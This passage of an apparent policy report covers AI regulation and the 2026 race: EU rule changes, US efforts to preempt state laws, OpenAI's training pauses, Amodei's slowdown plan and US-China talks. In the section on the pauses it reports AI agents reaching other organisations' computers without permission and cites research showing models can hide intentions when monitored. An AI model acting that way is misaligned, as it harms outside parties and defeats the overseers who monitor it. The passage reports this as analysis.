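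Legislators also used the Omnibus to weaken companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, narrow the definition of a safety component so that fewer products count as high-risk, and let more small companies use a simpler system of quality control. Missing standards can't explain these changes, which save companies money whether or not the standards are ready, so cutting costs was a separate motive.

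But Parliament and the member states did not loosen the rules as much as the Commission wanted. The Commission had proposed moving the duty to promote staff training from companies to governments, and ending the duty to register systems that are used in high-risk areas but that their makers consider exempt. The legislators kept lighter versions of both duties. In a race to the bottom, one would expect them to loosen the rules more than the Commission proposed.

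The votes are weak evidence of legislators' motives. Mondaq (2026) reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about product-safety laws. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. Without the delay, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August with standards still unfinished, so even a legislator who did not fear American competition had a reason to support it.

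Lobbying is hard to separate from fear of falling behind because companies use that fear as an argument. A legislator who repeats that argument may believe it or may simply want to please an employer in their district. According to PYMNTS, the Trump administration also used trade talks to press the Commission to remove rules that the administration thought too hard on American companies. A government that gives in to such pressure is afraid of losing trade, which is different from being afraid of falling behind in AI.

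The Commission estimated that the amendments would save €297 million to €433 million, or at most about one euro for each of the 440 million people in the single market. That would do almost nothing to close a 30 per cent gap in output, although the estimate leaves out any new business that simpler rules might encourage. The Commission carried out no formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

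### What Europe kept and added

The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, although Draghi had singled them out for criticism. It would probably have loosened them if it had mainly feared falling behind at the frontier. Since August 2025 companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

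The Omnibus also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The office needs enough staff to use these powers, and the Commission estimated that the new work would require the equivalent of 53 full-time employees.

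The two new bans also cover more than tools designed to make illegal images. A company breaks the law if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use its image generator to undress real people and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Some companies therefore have to build and maintain filters they would not otherwise have needed.

Still, the bans are weak evidence that Europe would accept a competitive loss for safety, because a company can block such images without falling behind in AI. The duties on general-purpose models are better evidence, but most of those models are American. Although Europe has a few developers of its own, such as Mistral in France, it can regulate frontier models without slowing many European companies. It postponed the high-risk rules, which affect far more European companies, including manufacturers that put AI into their products. A country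 that is behind may therefore find it easier to regulate the part of AI in which it has least to lose.

### The American attempt to override the states

The United States is ahead in AI, yet its federal government has tried harder than the EU to prevent regulation. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

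Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan called for less federal regulation and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also accepted "prudent" state laws and asked for government evaluations of the national security risks from frontier models. In December President Trump went further with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

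Judging by the plan's title, fear of losing a race was almost certainly one motive. Technology companies also object to state AI laws for a reason unrelated to China. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025, and a company that operates nationwide may have to follow many different definitions and procedures. A strict national law would solve that problem just as well as a lax one. But the administration attacked state laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them, which suggests it wanted fewer rules as well as more uniform ones.

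Its campaign had some success. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there to oppose it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The change clearly loosened the law, though Colorado also had its own reasons to avoid a long legal fight.

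Other states went ahead. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, has required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. Within weeks of Trump's order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which puts similar duties on large developers from January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315, and Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 after CCIA asked him to veto it. State laws like these generally apply to companies that do business in the state, so a company can't avoid them by moving its headquarters. That removes much of the pressure on states to attract companies with weaker rules.

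Congress has since become less willing to override the states. A House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. In July, the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

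Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her new version of the bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and a Republican president could veto the bill. Still, an election changed the prospects for American AI regulation within weeks, without any easing of the rivalry with China. Fear of falling behind influences these decisions, but domestic politics can outweigh it.

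### Regulation and competition side by side

China is in the same contest and has been adding rules. Since 15 July 2026 it has regulated AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. The government's December 2025 draft required providers to intervene when users showed signs of addiction and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. China has also required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, partly to control their political content. These rules complicate the argument that regulation would hand victory to China, because China regulates its own companies too.

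These Chinese rules govern how companies offer AI to the public but don't stop a laboratory from training a more capable model, so China can enforce them while competing. The same is true of Europe's ban on sexual images and of American laws that require developers to publish safety plans.

So far there is little sign of a race to the bottom between governments. Draghi compared Europe with the United States, and the US government put pressure on the EU, so American policy probably contributed to Europe's delay. But there is no sign that the US or China loosened any rules in response, and the American campaign against state AI laws began before the Omnibus existed. Europe mostly postponed its rules and made some of them permanently lighter, while the US government tried to remove rules and only partly succeeded.

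A law that could slow a country's best AI companies would be a harder test. Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. If the new Congress takes up that proposal, its members will have to decide whether they would use that power with a Chinese competitor only a few months behind.

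## The pauses of 2026 and the talks between Washington and Beijing

OpenAI paused parts of its AI training twice in 2026, although no law required it to. In September the heads of several leading companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. These events are the best test so far of whether AI companies can hold back during a race. Also in September, the American and Chinese governments set up regular talks on AI, but these focused on accidents and military use rather than on the speed of development.

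### What OpenAI stopped

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. On 18 August, OpenAI gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, a level of ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading AI company has publicly slowed work on a model because of its hacking ability.

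Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August statement, its *Path to Astra* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
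| Some research in which its best models could use online tools | From July | Resumed case by case, with much of it still halted on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed under tighter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |

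The pause in the bottom row followed another incident in September. OpenAI used the time to look for weaknesses in its defences and repair them. The main halts have therefore ended, although on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI also changed its rules on when to stop work. It used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious behaviour. In the most serious cases, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes OpenAI readier to stop, because nobody has to win an argument about the schedule first.

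Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What the pauses cost

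OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The two training pauses of known length total 25 days, about an eighth of the seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models, so they did little to help China catch up. They mattered more in the competition with other American companies, where 25 days could be a company's entire lead.

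OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Astra scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and also below a model by Meta, on a broad index of AI ability compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. A few days later, Artificial Analysis changed the make-up of the index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied. Astra did much better than its predecessor on hacking tests and at finding information in very long texts. These results show no obvious sign of a lost month, though nobody knows how Astra would have scored if OpenAI had not paused.

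It is even harder to tell whether OpenAI lost customers. Karpf wrote in mid-September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic was winning the race and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Those quarters had probably ended before OpenAI's first pause, so Anthropic's success must have had other causes. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models throughout. NASA did the reverse after the Apollo 1 fire, when it stopped flying astronauts but kept building spacecraft. A company that stops developing but keeps selling loses little income at first, and loses more later if its next model is late.

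The new monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do about 17 per cent less of that work (1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83), and this reduction would last as long as the monitoring. A rival that did without it would save the money. The protection is also incomplete. OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model can learn to hide its intentions when it knows it is being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

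### Amodei's plan for a slower race

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains his two main reasons. Companies were starting to use AI to build its own successors, which could make progress much faster, and the July incident at OpenAI showed how agents could go beyond their assigned task. He feared that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving in the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

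He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
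3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic promised to take the first step without waiting for others. The second step is legally difficult because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

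He hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. The democracies probably couldn't gain that much time on their own. If American companies are seven months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 14 months. The American companies make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain seven months for safety work. At quarter speed, the lead lasts just over nine months, and they again gain seven. However they spread the delay, they can't gain more time than their lead without being overtaken.

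Gan is more optimistic, because in his model a laggard slows down when it has less to copy. In the model, the leader also gains time if it can slow the laggard's own research or reduce what the laggard copies.

Amodei's plan would slow China's research by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to the country. It would also reduce copying through better protection against the theft of models and measures to stop rivals from training on a leading model's answers. He thought the slowdown in AI development must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He argued that refusing to build AI at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

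### The replies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to let outside evaluators in as well. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outside evaluation does not by itself slow development, so Altman's promise gives little indication of whether OpenAI would accept a limit on speed.

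Dave Karpf agreed that a commercial race would lead to bad results, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors that it could eventually compete for a market worth $30 trillion. A company in first place has an interest in a plan that slows everyone down, because it keeps its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have governments set the limits, but a weaker objection to the limits themselves. It also doesn't explain why Altman agreed, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing.

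In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. He also claimed that competition can improve safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he wrote that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea but suspected that some recruits may just say what Anthropic wants to hear. He also argued that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that a company can set such an example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to stay in front.

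President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and adds that Altman responded indirectly by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said when he met President Xi Jinping in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

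The Chinese response was hostile too. According to Alberto, Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". This is a second-hand account of what Xi said, but it is easy to see why China would object. Amodei was asking for tighter chip controls now and an understanding with China later. If both countries then slowed down equally, China would stay behind. Tighter controls would let the United States slow down alone for longer, but they may also make it harder to persuade China to slow down.

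The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits, which resemble Amodei's evaluators, but sets no limit on how fast companies may advance. An auditor could catch a company breaking its own rules, but a company with weak rules could pass every audit and still be reckless.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take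 place by November but did not say what would count as an incident. Both governments agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term in these agreements does not mean AI far more capable than people.

Experts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what a warning channel would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested limiting the channel to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident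 affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

Such a channel could prevent a war. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may think it is under attack, and the other government could quickly call to explain that a test had gone wrong. But the caller would reveal a failure, and perhaps what its AI can do. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

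Before the next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he reported an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The presidents met before the November deadline, but in the reported account Bessent mentioned neither an exchange of testing methods nor a definition of an incident. It is unclear how much of the planned dialogue took place.

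Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. The word "major" is open to interpretation. A single drone that chooses its own target, like the one Dubow describes in Ukraine, would probably not count as a major operation. A country under attack also could not tell from the wreckage whether an officer had approved the strike or a computer had ordered it.

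Neither government had to give up any AI capability. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had ruled out anything more ambitious in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

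Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The presidents were expected to meet again at a summit in Miami in December.

### A dilemma inside a dilemma

Many people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma at two levels. No company dares to slow down alone. A government could make all its companies slow down together, but it fears that a foreign rival would get ahead. Gan adds that the rival has the same fear.

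Several events of 2026 fit this description. After the July incidents, more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, as one would expect if they thought their own employers could not slow down alone. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and in September its head called for a joint slowdown.

OpenAI's pauses fit less well, because the company stopped twice without any promise from its rivals. In August, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

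OpenAI most likely paused because it would have suffered most from another incident. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Further damage could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and strict new laws, so a short pause was probably in its own interest even if every rival kept going. It restarted training once it thought its defences were good enough. A company may be willing to pause to fix a problem but not to develop AI more slowly for years, especially when the main danger is one that everyone would share. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company can sometimes stop alone, but much weaker evidence about whether one could accept a permanently slower pace.

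The response to Amodei's essay looks more like a stag hunt. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. If he and Amodei also mean what they say about speed, the companies need penalties less than they need a way to trust each other. Nobody has tested this, because no company has accepted a limit on speed that depends on the others accepting it too.

Trump's statements suggest that he would rather race and win than slow down with China. If so, the American government isn't in a dilemma, and a credible Chinese offer to slow down would not change its policy. It could still change its mind if it came to see the danger as greater or victory as less valuable.

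American officials also disagree with the companies about how soon China could catch up. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips and that it had ordered few of the American H200s it was allowed to buy. If he is right, the government could make American companies slow down for several months at little risk of being overtaken. It has the power to solve the companies' dilemma at home, and in Gan's example it could do so for a year without China's help. It holds back at least partly because of a belief about the race, and the evidence for that belief is mixed.

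The warning channel poses little dilemma because both countries gain from avoiding an accidental war. The military agreement is closer to a dilemma because an army that lets AI act without waiting for an officer may react faster. Each side therefore has a reason to cheat, and neither can detect whether the other is cheating.

### What inspectors would have to check

A joint slowdown would need much stronger checks than anything the two governments have discussed. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause:

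- each country declares how much computing power it has;
- inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres;
- companies train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited;
- researchers make their work open to the other side.

Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, do safety research or train a more capable model. Such inspections would be intrusive, although Amodei's embedded evaluators would do something similar inside companies. If American companies got used to those evaluators, the two countries would at least have some experience of what inspectors can find and how long it takes.

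Inspectors would not have to find every chip. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips. A country that hid 20,000 equally good ones would need at least five times as long to repeat that run, giving inspectors more time to find the site. Better training methods would shorten that time by letting a secret project do more with fewer chips. This is why the proposal includes open research as well as inspections, although research is much harder to inspect than a building.

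Another problem is that Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's illustrative example could hold. A pause that long would probably need much cheaper inspections, or terms that make cheating less attractive.

His example also leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets, which may matter more to governments than money. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this danger explains why arms control is rare. A real agreement might therefore be harder to reach than the one in his example, even if both governments wanted it.
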